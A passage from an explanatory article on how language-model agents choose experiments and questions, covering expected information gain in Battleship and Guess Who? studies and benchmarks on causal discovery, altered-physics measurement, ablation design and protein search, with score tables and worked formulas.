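where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. This is the second form of EIG given earlier, uncertainty about the answer minus noise. The noise term is $H_b(0.1)$, or 0.469 bits. The first term is largest, at one bit, when yes and no are equally likely, so no question can be worth more than 0.531 bits.

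If the correct answer to a question has only a 10% chance of being "yes", the Captain will hear "yes" with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. That has an entropy of 0.680 bits, which leaves an EIG of 0.21 bits. The question is weak partly because a "yes" would be hard to believe. The Captain hears a true "yes" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a false one with probability 0.9 × 0.1, also 0.09, so a "yes" has only even odds of being true. The split doesn't have to be even, though. A question with a 30% chance of "yes" has an EIG of 0.46 bits.

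A shot is also an experiment, and its result is never wrong. Ships cover about a fifth of the board, and a shot with a one-in-five chance of hitting gives at least 0.72 bits of information, more than any question can under the 10% assumption. The Captain should still ask questions because asking one doesn't use up a shot.

### Three jobs for the calculator

Grand and colleagues let the calculator take over up to three of the Captain's jobs. To choose a question, the language model proposes several candidates and the calculator picks the one with the highest EIG. To choose a shot, the calculator adds up, for each hidden tile, the weight of the sampled boards that have a ship there, and fires at the tile with the highest total. The third job is deciding whether to ask or shoot. The calculator takes the best question it has and asks it if

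$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_u P(\text{hit at } u \mid y)\Big] \;>\; \max_u P(\text{hit at } u)$$

where $u$ is a tile, $y$ is the answer and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.95 for hits that come a turn later.

Suppose the best tile has a 50% chance of a hit, and the Captain can ask a question that is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no". After a "yes", that tile would have an 80% chance. After a "no", a different tile would be best, at 40%. The average chance of a hit after asking is therefore 60%. Applying the discount gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, which is more than 0.50, so the Captain should ask. If the same tile were best after either answer, the average would be 50% and the Captain should shoot. This is the value-of-information test from the drug example, with hits in place of money and a discount in place of a price.

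The rule looks only one step ahead and ignores the information a shot would provide. It also considers only the question with the highest EIG, even though a less informative one might improve the next shot more. Grand and colleagues chose the rule for its simplicity and don't present it as the best policy. Unlike the box game, Battleship therefore has no exact optimum to score against, and the agents can only be compared with people and one another.

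### Information gained and information used

The three model Captains were Llama-4-Scout, a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Only GPT-5 is a reasoning model. Each version played 54 games. The targeting score in the table is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit and the share of ship tiles found. The win rates come from the conference version of the paper, in which Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) compared games on the same board and gave the win to whoever sank the ships in fewer shots.

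| Captain | Targeting score | Questions | Bits per question | Wins against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 | – |
| Calculator alone, no questions | 0.614 | 0 | – | 46% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 | 8% |
| … calculator picks questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.469 | 11% |
| … calculator picks shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.266 | 62% |
| … calculator picks both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.479 | 78% |
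| … and when to ask | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.490 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 | 20% |
| … calculator picks questions | 0.471 | 14.3 | 0.476 | 20% |
| … calculator picks shots | 0.727 | 12.0 | 0.348 | 75% |
| … calculator picks both | 0.753 | 11.6 | 0.501 | 81% |
| … and when to ask | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.513 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 74% |

On their own, the two weaker models wasted many questions on things the Captain could already infer. Such questions made up 18.5% of Llama's total and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, compared with 2.8% of people's and 0.2% of GPT-5's. Picking the best of several candidate questions almost eliminated the redundant ones and nearly doubled the information gained from Llama's average question. But Llama's targeting score rose by only 0.026, and GPT-4o's by 0.021.

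EIG measures what an ideal reasoner would learn from an answer. To benefit, the Captain has to combine up to 15 unreliable answers with the uncovered tiles and the shapes of the remaining ships, and work out which tile is most likely to hide a ship. The weaker models couldn't do this. The calculator, playing alone and asking no questions, beat unaided Llama in 98% of matched games, although Llama had asked about 15 questions in each. When the calculator picked the shots and Llama still asked its own mediocre questions, Llama's win rate against people rose from 8% to 62%.

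Better questions may even have been harder to use. For GPT-4o, the calculator chose the question of whether any part of a ship was in D1, D2, D3, E7 or H1. The answer provides 0.51 bits because there is about an even chance that at least one of the five tiles contains part of a ship, but it doesn't show which one to shoot at. When the calculator also chose the shots, good questions cut Llama's average game from 24.9 shots to 21.7, and GPT-4o's from 22.4 to 21.1.

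GPT-5 gained almost nothing when the calculator chose its questions, shots or both, so it was probably doing something similar in its own reasoning. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 with the ask-or-shoot rule because of the cost.

### Eight questions or fifteen

People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions, some early and some later in the game. The weaker models asked 14 or 15, mostly at the start. A question asked before the first shot can only divide the whole board, but one asked after a hit can reveal which way the ship runs. The ask-or-shoot rule spread the questions over the game but didn't reduce their number. Both models that used it asked nearly all 15. The rule saved Llama 0.7 shots per game and GPT-4o 1.0, less than the calculator's other contributions did, and GPT-4o asked 3.4 more questions with the rule.

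When questions are free, stopping at eight is a mild form of premature commitment, not a sign of skill. Among the human pairs, those who asked more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be only because keener players both ask more and score higher. The prompt may have misled GPT-5, since Captains were told to find the ships "as efficiently as possible" but not that questions were free.

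Llama with all three additions beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games. It needed 1.8 fewer shots on average but asked seven more questions. If each question had counted as more than about a quarter of a shot, GPT-5 would have had the lower total, though both models might have played differently under that rule.

The difference in computing cost was much larger. The Llama Captain's 54 games cost $1.44, about 1% of GPT-5's $143.83. GPT-4o with the same additions cost $50.82. The Llama figure uses Llama's rate for every token, so it leaves out the charges for GPT-5's answers as Spotter. Llama cost less to run when the calculator chose the shots, at $0.60 against $1.20 unaided, because the model no longer had to reason about where to fire.

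The human opponents were not experts either. In MIT News' *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026), Valerio Pepe, one of the two lead authors, says that expert players are still hard for any of the models to beat.

### Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Guess Who?*, in which the player must identify one of 100 characters by asking yes-or-no questions about features such as hats and hair. The player asks eight questions and then makes a single guess, so the player doesn't have to decide when to stop asking.

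| Who chooses | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Calculator picks questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Calculator picks guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Calculator picks both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Better questions alone seem to have helped more in *Guess Who?* than in Battleship, and for GPT-4o they helped more than better guesses did. With 60 games per condition, gaps of five to fifteen points could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense because crossing names off a visible list after each answer is much easier for a model than updating probabilities over 64 tiles. How well information gain works as a measure of good decisions therefore depends on how hard the answers are to use.

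The answers in this game must have been more reliable than the 10% noise figure implies. Identifying one character among 100 takes 6.6 bits, and eight questions at 0.531 bits each would supply at most 4.2, too few for GPT-4o to have been right 90% of the time. The bits reported for this game are therefore better used to rank questions than to measure how much GPT-4o learned.

### Who builds the model of the world?

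All of this depends on a program that can produce legal Battleship boards on demand. Someone had to write this program to give the agents the whole space of hypotheses, which was easy because the rules of the game specify every possible board. A chemist looking for the cause of a failed reaction has no such list of possibilities. Grand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that agents might learn such a program instead. In Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*, Yuanqi Du, who works on AI for chemistry, describes understanding the whole space of hypotheses as the hardest part.

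Language models can write some of these programs themselves. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a model writes a game's rules as code, and a conventional planning program uses the code to choose moves. This worked better on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four than having the language model choose moves directly. But a world model written this way could correctly predict what happened in randomly played games and still lead to poor play. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the agent must discover how a system works while choosing experiments on it. BED-LLM avoids a separate simulator by taking its probabilities from the language model, but these can be badly wrong, as Qwen3-8B's confidence in its own answers was.

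### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Llama-4-Scout and GPT-5 from 2025, so the Battleship scores come from models well behind the current ones. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six newer models on a related game. One copy of a model asks questions to work out which of up to 1,024 paragraphs is the target, and another copy, which knows the target, answers. Each model played 68 games. Claude Opus 5 won 28, and the other five, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, won between 45 and 56 each.

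The newer models almost never named a paragraph that their evidence had ruled out. This is easier than finding the most likely tile in Battleship, but it suggests that they keep track of what they have been told. Their failures mostly had other causes. Bad answers accounted for 82% of Opus 5's failures, while for the other five models the more common problem, at 63%, was failing to tell the target apart from similar paragraphs. The only two of the six models that got a full bit of information from each question were also the only two that sometimes divided the paragraphs by their titles, a simple way to split a long list in half.

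## Buying evidence about causes: Causal Discovery Bench

In research on causes, unlike in Battleship, an agent can get an accurate answer to a different question from the one it has to settle. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem. The agent studies a simulated population, much like the customers in a website's experiments, with one outcome and a set of variables that might influence it. It must find the variables that directly cause the outcome and estimate how strong each effect is. The variables have random strings for names, so the agent can't rely on what it has read about them.

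The agent can buy two kinds of data, observations and experiments, up to a fixed budget. An observation is a row of measurements on one member of the population, taken without intervening. In an experiment, which costs more per row, the agent picks one or more variables and two sets of values for them, and the simulator applies each set to a random half of the sample. The main score is exact recovery, the share of attempts in which the agent names exactly the right set of direct causes. Saving money doesn't raise this score, so the benchmark is a better test of what agents buy than of whether they know when to stop.

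### Direct and total effects

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each variable it affects directly. Suppose a shop's graph is emails → visits → sales, where each extra email leads to 2 more visits and each visit adds $3 of sales. An ordinary test that changes the number of emails and lets visits change in response will find that each email adds $6 of sales. The shop needs to know this total effect before sending more emails, but an agent that reports emails as a direct cause of sales is wrong, because emails affect sales only through visits.

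In a linear system like this one, the total effect of a variable $X_j$ on the outcome $Y$ multiplies the strengths of the arrows along each path and adds up the paths:

$$\text{total effect of } X_j = \sum_{\text{paths from } X_j \text{ to } Y}\;\prod_{\text{arrows on the path}} a$$

The direct effect is the strength of the single arrow from $X_j$ to $Y$, if there is one. To isolate it, the agent can run a controlled contrast, which changes one candidate and holds all the others fixed:

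$$\text{direct effect of } X_j = \frac{\bar{Y}_{+} - \bar{Y}_{-}}{2}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{+}$ is the average outcome when the agent sets $X_j$ to 1 and every other candidate to 0, and $\bar{Y}_{-}$ is the average when it sets $X_j$ to −1 and keeps the others at 0. The two settings are two units apart, hence the division by two. With visits held fixed, changing the number of emails doesn't affect the outcome, so the contrast is 0 and the agent can rule out emails.

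The total effect can also hide a direct cause. If each email also annoyed customers enough to lose $5 of sales, its total effect would be only $1, which a small test could easily miss. *Direct and Indirect Effects* gives the example of a birth control pill suspected of raising the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk.

The agent can sometimes separate the two effects using observations too, by comparing customers who received different numbers of emails but visited equally often. Regression extends this comparison to the whole sample, estimating the effect of one variable while adjusting for the others. It works in this benchmark because the agent can see every variable that matters.

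### What a competent agent would spend

Liu and colleagues based the budgets on what a competent statistician who doesn't know the graph would spend. The statistician would first buy about ten observations per variable and use the correlations among the variables to discard unlikely candidates, then run one controlled contrast for each remaining candidate.

The size of that contrast depends on statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose each group has $n$ rows, and the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ once the other variables are fixed. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. A test at the usual 5% level detects a difference if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real difference $\delta$ to pass 80% of the time, it must be another 0.84 standard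 errors out, or 2.8 in all. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many rows. An agent that leaves the other variables free needs more rows still, because their variation adds noise. The two phases together cost

$$B_{\text{test}} = 10(p+1)\,c_o + \min(2k,\,p)\,\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta_{\min}^2}\,c_e$$

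where $p$ is the number of variables, $k$ the number of direct causes, $\delta_{\min}$ the smallest effect the simulator can generate, and $c_o$ and $c_e$ the prices of an observed and an experimental row. Screening lets some innocent variables through, so the formula allows for up to twice as many contrasts as there are real causes.

As an illustration, with 10 variables, 2 direct causes, a variance of 0.1, a smallest effect of 0.5, and prices of 0.1 and 1, screening costs 11. Each contrast takes 6.4 rows, so four cost 25.6, bringing the total to 36.6. The formula counts $n$ rows in total, although the derivation requires $n$ in each group. The smaller number is still enough because the candidate differs by two units between the groups, so their outcomes differ by at least $2\delta_{\min}$.

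By default, agents get five times this sum. With an 80% chance of success on each contrast, the chance of getting the whole problem right is much lower than 80%. A scripted version of the procedure, which tests every variable, found the exact set of causes in 79 of 300 trials with the basic sum and in 296 with five times as much.

Another script did just as well for a fifth of the money. It bought only observations, ran a regression, and was right in 296 of 300 trials on the basic sum. Six language models tried the same kinds of problem with a median budget of 8.6 times the basic sum and got 16 of 48 right. Running no experiments can therefore be the best choice in this benchmark, so it is hard to judge agents by how many they run.

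### Bad experiments or bad analysis?

Liu and colleagues ran 6,727 episodes with 13 models. Each episode was a single attempt at one problem. In 3,802 episodes the effects were linear. In the other 2,925 the effect of a direct cause varied with its dose, and the agent had to estimate a curve. For every variable an agent got wrong, a program checked the experiments the agent had run on it and attributed the error to the first step that had failed. It attributed 94.4% of the linear errors and 84.5% of the nonlinear ones to the design of the experiments, which meant the agent had not collected adequate evidence to interpret.

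However, the program ignored observations, so it counted a variable that an agent had never experimented on as untested, even if the agent had observed it a hundred times. The researchers therefore ran their own regressions on the observations that agents had bought, and recounted the linear errors as if the agents had known the results.

| What went wrong | Experiments only | Crediting observations too |
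|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Tested it without holding the others fixed | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Tested it with too few rows | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Had the evidence but gave the wrong answer | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Submitted with the question still open | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| *Design errors (first three rows)* | *94.0%* | *31.3%* |

In 80% of the episodes with stored observations, the agent had already bought enough of them to identify the direct causes. The second column is too harsh as a judgement of the agents, since they never ran those regressions and, without extra tools, would have had to do them in their own reasoning. But most of the errors can be described equally well as a failure to design experiments or a failure to analyse data. The 94% figure also depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model from Anthropic, which made 2,876 of the linear errors. No other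 model in the breakdown made more than 134.

A more direct comparison gave Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data on 15 problems, with the option to buy more. It named the right causes in 14 problems when the data came from controlled contrasts, and in 9 when the data came from experiments that left the other variables free. With so few problems, the gap may be partly due to chance, but it fits what the model did elsewhere. In another 15 problems, where Sonnet 4.6 saw the causal graph and only had to estimate the effects, it ran no controlled contrasts.

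The shape of the graph affects which mistakes agents make. Uncontrolled tests caused 44% of errors in graphs with intermediate variables, but only 1% in graphs without them, where a total effect is the same as a direct one. In larger graphs, agents mainly left more work unfinished. Sonnet 4.6 left an average of 4.6 variables unresolved in graphs with 6 variables and 8.5 in graphs with 18, but its recall on the variables it did resolve hardly changed.

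### Ten controlled experiments or none

Of six models that worked on the same 15 linear problems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per episode and the other four ran at most one. A similar gap appeared in the nonlinear problems, where eight models had medians between 5 and 12 controlled experiments without any guidance, and Sonnet 4.6 (with and without extended thinking) and Qwen3.7 Plus had medians of 0 or 1. The newer and stronger models were mostly in the group that ran more, so failing to control experiments is no longer typical of the best agents. Agents also have this difficulty outside causal graphs. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, reports a large drop in performance on tasks that need controlled comparisons.

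OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in 100% of its linear episodes. Two other models that ran controlled experiments without being told to did so in only 60% and 53% of theirs, so running such experiments is not enough by itself. A model's price tier is also a poor guide to how well it will do. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap model, scored 91% on a harder set of problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 36%. However, each was tested on only 11 problems, and they were not the same problems. On the nonlinear tasks, the Pro model's typical error was about half that of Flash.

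Agents can also be right without good evidence. The two weakest of the six models settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causes by experiment, yet named exactly the right set in 13% and 33% of episodes. Some of these answers may have been inferred from observations, which the 2% and 5% figures exclude, and others may have been lucky guesses, but both get full credit under exact recovery.

To separate right answers from right explanations, *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents both on predicting a crystal's resonance frequency and on describing the causal graph behind it. With observations alone on graphs of six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92% of the time but scored only 0.47 out of 1 on the graph. Yang and colleagues treat this as predictive success without causal understanding. Their detailed results suggest a more generous interpretation, because the model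 had a perfect score on the arrows leading into the frequency. The arrows it missed were elsewhere in the graph and didn't matter to the prediction, just as crystal form didn't matter to the decision in the drug example.

### Four remedies

Liu and colleagues tried four ways of helping the agents without retraining them. The results here are for the linear problems.

| Remedy | Exact recovery | Controlled experiments |
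|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | 17% → 78% | None below the top budget; in 15% of episodes there |
| Statistical tools, smallest budget | Above 78% | Fewer than one every two episodes |
| Cap on rows per purchase | 21% → 64% | 22% → 73% of episodes |
| Written procedure, three models | 87%, 73% and 40% | 0 → between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode |

With a larger budget, the agent tested more variables, but just as carelessly. At the smallest budget, 90% of its errors came from variables it had never tested. At the largest, none did, and 81% came from uncontrolled tests, although there were only 16 errors to classify. In the nonlinear problems, a larger budget also led to better experiments. The median number of controlled contrasts rose from 4 to 14, and the rate of exact recovery rose from 10% to 73%, but a script reached 82% on the smallest budget. Budgets matter less when agents don't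 use them up. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which simulates real laboratories, only 8 of the 21 failed runs by Claude Opus 5.5 had spent at least 90% of the money.

Four basic statistical tools helped the agent far more than 125 times the data did. They let it get answers out of cheap observations, much as the calculator in Battleship let weak models use the answers to their questions. Tools that analyse the structure of a causal graph made no difference. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) found that even basic tools could be unhelpful. When their agents had tests of correlation and independence, they ran fewer interventions, and Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 31.7% to 28.0%. Their task was to find the direction of every arrow in the graph, which correlations often can't reveal, whereas Liu and colleagues ask only for the causes of one outcome, which a regression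 can identify. The right tools depend on the question, and a larger set is not always better. In the nonlinear problems, a single curve-fitting tool reduced the median error from 0.094 to 0.076, but with a set of sixteen tools that included it, the error was 0.102.

The cap limited how many rows an agent could buy at once. An agent that spends heavily on one precise measurement has less left for others, as happens wherever precision costs money. Recovery was highest with a cap of 7 rows, close to the 6.58 given by the power formula. Choosing that cap required knowing the noise and the smallest effect worth finding, so the researchers had done part of the agent's planning. It is less obvious why smaller purchases should lead an agent to hold the other variables fixed. Perhaps small uncontrolled tests gave such noisy results that the agent looked for a cleaner design.

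The written procedure had five steps. In the nonlinear version, the agent first takes some observations, then runs a controlled contrast on each candidate, tries at least four doses of every confirmed cause, spends the rest of its budget where it reduces uncertainty most per unit of cost, and stops once the causes and their curves are settled. With this procedure, agents used only controlled experiments in 178 of 195 episodes, compared with 32 of 195 without it. A different prompt explained the goal more carefully, telling agents to report direct causes and exclude indirect ones, but it raised the count only to 48 of 194 and didn't reduce the error. The agents' main problem was apparently that they lacked a method, which a clearer goal didn't give them.

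Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can give a model the behaviour but not the capability, since none of the three guided models matched GPT-6 Astra. That seems too pessimistic for the linear problems, where two of the three scored 87% and 73%, higher than the two models that scored 60% and 53% without instructions. The conclusion fits the nonlinear problems better, because guidance cut the median error of the three weakest models from 0.51 to 0.25, while Astra's was 0.05 without guidance.

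### When some causes are hidden

Observations go so far in Causal Discovery Bench because the agent can see every variable. Suppose loyal customers sign up for more emails and also buy more, but the shop has no record of loyalty. A regression would then overstate how much the emails increase sales. An experiment that sets the number of emails at random removes the link between loyalty and emails, so hidden causes are a good reason to pay for experiments. If the agent can't set the variable, it may have no way to get the right answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many real problems are like this.

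*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes hidden causes and misleading records. In one scenario, the agent designs drones and sees only those that survive their missions. Many survivors have damaged antennas, which suggests strengthening the antenna. But a working antenna reveals a drone's position, so drones whose antennas kept working were shot down more often. The best of 30 models reached a survival rate of 68.0%, when 78% to 85% was possible, depending on the scenario. Other language models graded the causal reasoning and gave credit in only 5% to 7% of sessions. Most of the models tested were older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results are a better guide to how hard the problem is than to what agents can do now.

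*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did test GPT-6 Astra on hidden causes. The agent has 15 experiments, with about 25 controls to choose from, to find out why a production system's output has dropped and recommend a fix. Astra found a working fix in 53% of cases, and in 43% it also explained the cause correctly. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a fix in 51%. Across all 12 models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, which supports the view that finding the evidence is harder than interpreting it.

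Astra's good habits carried over. In its first run through the problems, it tested, by itself, a control that affected the cause in 94% of cases, but it tried a working fix in only half. Its failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Part of the trouble was keeping track of results, because the agent normally saw only its latest result and its own notes. When it could see the full history, it both fixed and explained the fault in 56% of cases, up from 41%. When the drop had two independent causes, no model fixed both in more than 6% of cases.

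## How precisely to measure: altered physics and ablation studies

As in Causal Discovery Bench, an agent with a fixed budget has to decide how precise each measurement should be. It can pay for a more precise reading, average several cheap readings, or test something else. Halving the error by averaging takes four times as many independent readings, so if the agent needs the extra precision, a reading that is twice as precise is worth up to four times the price of an ordinary one.

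### Three grades of reading

Jain, Bennani and colleagues, in *MaD Physics*, offer agents this choice in three simulated worlds: moving balls, a swirling fluid and a pair of quantum particles. The agent first buys observations, then predicts the state of the system at later times. In the first world, a few balls attract one another inside a box 20 units wide. At each step the agent decides how long to wait, which balls to observe and how good each reading should be. If it observes the set of balls $S$ and picks quality $q_i$ for ball $i$, it pays

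$$C = \sum_{i \in S} c(q_i)$$

out of a budget of 200.

| Quality | Price | Noise | Readings the budget buys | Cost of matching one high-quality reading by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.01 | 40 | 500 |
| High | 10 | 0.001 | 20 | 10 |

Averaging low-quality readings is impractical at these prices, and the balls move between readings anyway. Low-quality readings make sense only for observing the balls at more moments, when an error of 0.1 is too small to matter.

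The benchmark also changes the laws of physics so that an agent can't just recite a textbook. Ordinary gravity pulls two masses together with a force of $Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them. One altered version uses $Gm_1m_2/r$, so doubling the distance halves the force instead of quartering it. To tell the two laws apart, the agent has to see the balls at clearly different distances. In another version, the force swings between zero and twice its ordinary strength as the distance grows, and the agent has to observe many more distances to detect this.

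The score is the prediction error, averaged over five questions about the future. In the quantum world, for example, the agent gives the probability $\hat\rho_k$ of finding a particle in each region $k$, and the error compares these with the true values $\rho_k$:

$$\text{Error} = \sqrt{\sum_k (\hat\rho_k - \rho_k)^2}$$

Errors have no upper limit in the world of balls, so a model that predicts a ball far outside the box can have an error in the hundreds. Each model played with a basic prompt and with a strategy prompt, which tells it to list hypotheses with probabilities and buy the observation with the most expected information gain (EIG) per unit of cost. The table gives the error with the basic prompt, then with the strategy prompt.

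| Model | Balls, ordinary gravity | Balls, 1/r gravity | Ordinary fluid | Ordinary quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6.61 → 48.32 | 638.25 → 463.83 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.17 → 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.97 → 7.93 | 28.22 → 26.45 | 0.47 → 0.39 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.93 → 0.67 | 11.40 → 1.22 | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.05 |

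The strategy prompt helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in all six versions of the world of balls. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the four models, did worse with it in four of the six. Each figure covers only three random starting positions, so the small differences may be due to chance. With the basic prompt, Gemini 3 Flash was about as inaccurate under ordinary gravity as under 1/r gravity, which suggests that the strange law wasn't its main difficulty. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, familiar physics did interfere with its estimates. When Jain and colleagues told it the form of another altered law and asked only for the strength of the effect, its answers were consistently too low. All four models are well behind Google's current ones.

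### A bounce mistaken for a force

Prediction errors alone can't show whether an agent collected the wrong data or misread the right data. In one published run with three balls, Gemini 2.5 Flash did both.

The agent began by buying high-quality readings of all three balls after 0.1 seconds, to work out their accelerations. If a ball starts at $x_0$ with velocity $v_0$ and is at $x$ after time $t$, its acceleration is

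$$a = \frac{2\,(x - x_0 - v_0 t)}{t^2}$$

An error of $\sigma$ in the position therefore becomes an error of $2\sigma/t^2$ in the acceleration. At 0.1 seconds, even the best reading leaves an error of 0.2, but the accelerations that ordinary gravity predicted were all below 0.07. The agent had spent 30 on readings that couldn't test the law, yet it took their noise as a sign that ordinary gravity was wrong. At one second, low-quality readings would have given the same error for 6, and high-quality ones an error a hundred times smaller for the same 30.

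The agent then waited one second and took three more high-quality readings. One ball seemed to have accelerated at 2.7, about forty times the prediction, and the agent declared the inverse-square law "strongly rejected". But the ball had been moving at a speed of 1.57 towards a wall about one unit away. Under inverse-square gravity, a bounce off that wall would have put the ball at −9.21, where the agent saw it. The prompt had given the position of the walls. The published description of the run gives the law as 1/r gravity, but the early positions of all three balls fit inverse-square gravity far better, so the agent probably rejected the correct law.

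After that, the agent spent 109 of its 200 units on readings within a single half-second, although it could have observed the balls for up to 300 seconds. It gave up on finding a law, assumed constant acceleration and predicted that one ball would end up seven units of distance outside the box. Readings that used fewer units each and were spread over a longer time would have helped more, though the agent would still have had to notice the bounce.

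### Which parts to remove, and how many times

Machine learning researchers often run ablation studies, in which they remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Results vary between training runs, so researchers repeat each version with several random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. They can make each comparison more precise by using more seeds, or answer more questions by testing more removals.

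Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, had agents design such studies for 30 invented cases. In each case, a language model with six candidate components has improved on some datasets, and the agent has to find out why. It chooses which components to remove, each in a separate version of the model, and how many seeds to use per version. The cost of a design with a set $A$ of removals and $n$ seeds is

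$$C = 1 + 0.6\,|A| + 0.35\,n$$

The budgets are 4, 6 and 8. Removing all six components with nine seeds costs 1 + 3.6 + 3.15 = 7.75, which just fits the largest. There are 63 ways to choose at least one of the six components, and the agent can use 2 to 12 seeds, so it has 63 × 11 = 693 designs to choose from.

Removing the responsible component changes the simulated result by 1, and the noise is $0.55\sqrt{5/n}$. With two seeds the noise is 0.87, almost as large as the effect, and with nine it is 0.41. The researchers calculate the EIG of every design and score the agent's choice $d$ against the best one it could have afforded:

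$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{EIG}(d)/C(d)}{\max_{d':\,C(d') \le B}\ \mathrm{EIG}(d')/C(d')}$$

where $B$ is the budget. A design that exceeds the budget scores zero. Information per unit of cost is a sensible target if the agent can spend what it saves on other experiments. If it can run only one, it should buy the most informative design within the budget, even at a worse rate.

In one case with a budget of 8, a DeepSeek model proposed removing two components with eight seeds, which used 5.00 of the budget and scored 55.5%. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, the model proposed removing all six components with nine seeds, which scored 94.3%. The scores imply that the larger design provided about 2.6 times as much information while using 1.55 times as much of the budget.

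However, the formula adds a penalty for removals to a penalty for seeds, whereas in real training the number of runs is the number of model versions multiplied by the number of seeds. The larger design needs nine runs for each of seven versions, including the intact model. That makes 63 runs, about 2.6 times the 24 in the smaller design. If the formula had penalized the total number of runs, the two designs would have been almost equally efficient. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent would use computing time well.

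### What the agent gets to specify

Arxidin and colleagues varied how much of the design the agent had to supply. Software filled in the rest. The scores are percentages.

| What the agent supplies | DeepSeek, low effort | DeepSeek, maximum effort | Qwen3.8-27B, effort not set | Qwen3.8-27B, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an action | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Component to target | 25.4 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
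| Complete design | 76.9 | 74.2 | 61.0 | 53.3 |
| Complete design and prediction | 77.0 | 72.6 | 57.7 | 49.3 |

Averaged over the two effort settings, complete designs scored about 76% for DeepSeek and 57% for Qwen. The researchers report these as gains of 466% and 328% over naming an action, but that baseline is almost uninformative about the models. Whichever model named the action, the software substituted the same four small designs and averaged their scores. Three of the four used only two seeds, and one needed a budget of 4.1, more than the smallest budget allowed. When another prompt asked DeepSeek to discuss components and seeds in its reasons, the score didn't rise, because the software used only the action's name. Better default designs would have made the gains smaller even if the models had given the same answers.

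A fairer baseline is a design picked at random from those within the agent's budget, which scores 44.3% on average. Random choice would therefore account for half of DeepSeek's gain and about 70% of Qwen's. DeepSeek's designs were still clearly better than random ones. At low effort, Qwen's designs beat random ones by only nine points, or five when Qwen also had to make a prediction.

DeepSeek scored slightly lower at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort, though the differences were not statistically significant. The scores don't include the cost of reasoning, which would have widened the gap.

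### Measuring again or trying something new

Repeating a measurement can improve only the agent's knowledge of a candidate it has already tested. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how agents divide their budget between repeats and new candidates. The agent searches for the best of 160,000 protein-like strings, most of which don't work. It has 15 rounds of four measurements, with 7.3% noise on each reading. At the end it nominates one string and is scored on that string's true value, up to 8.76. One set of values is computer-generated, and another comes from real measurements of the protein GB1, with the names scrambled to prevent recall.

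| Agent | Repeats, generated | Final pick | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

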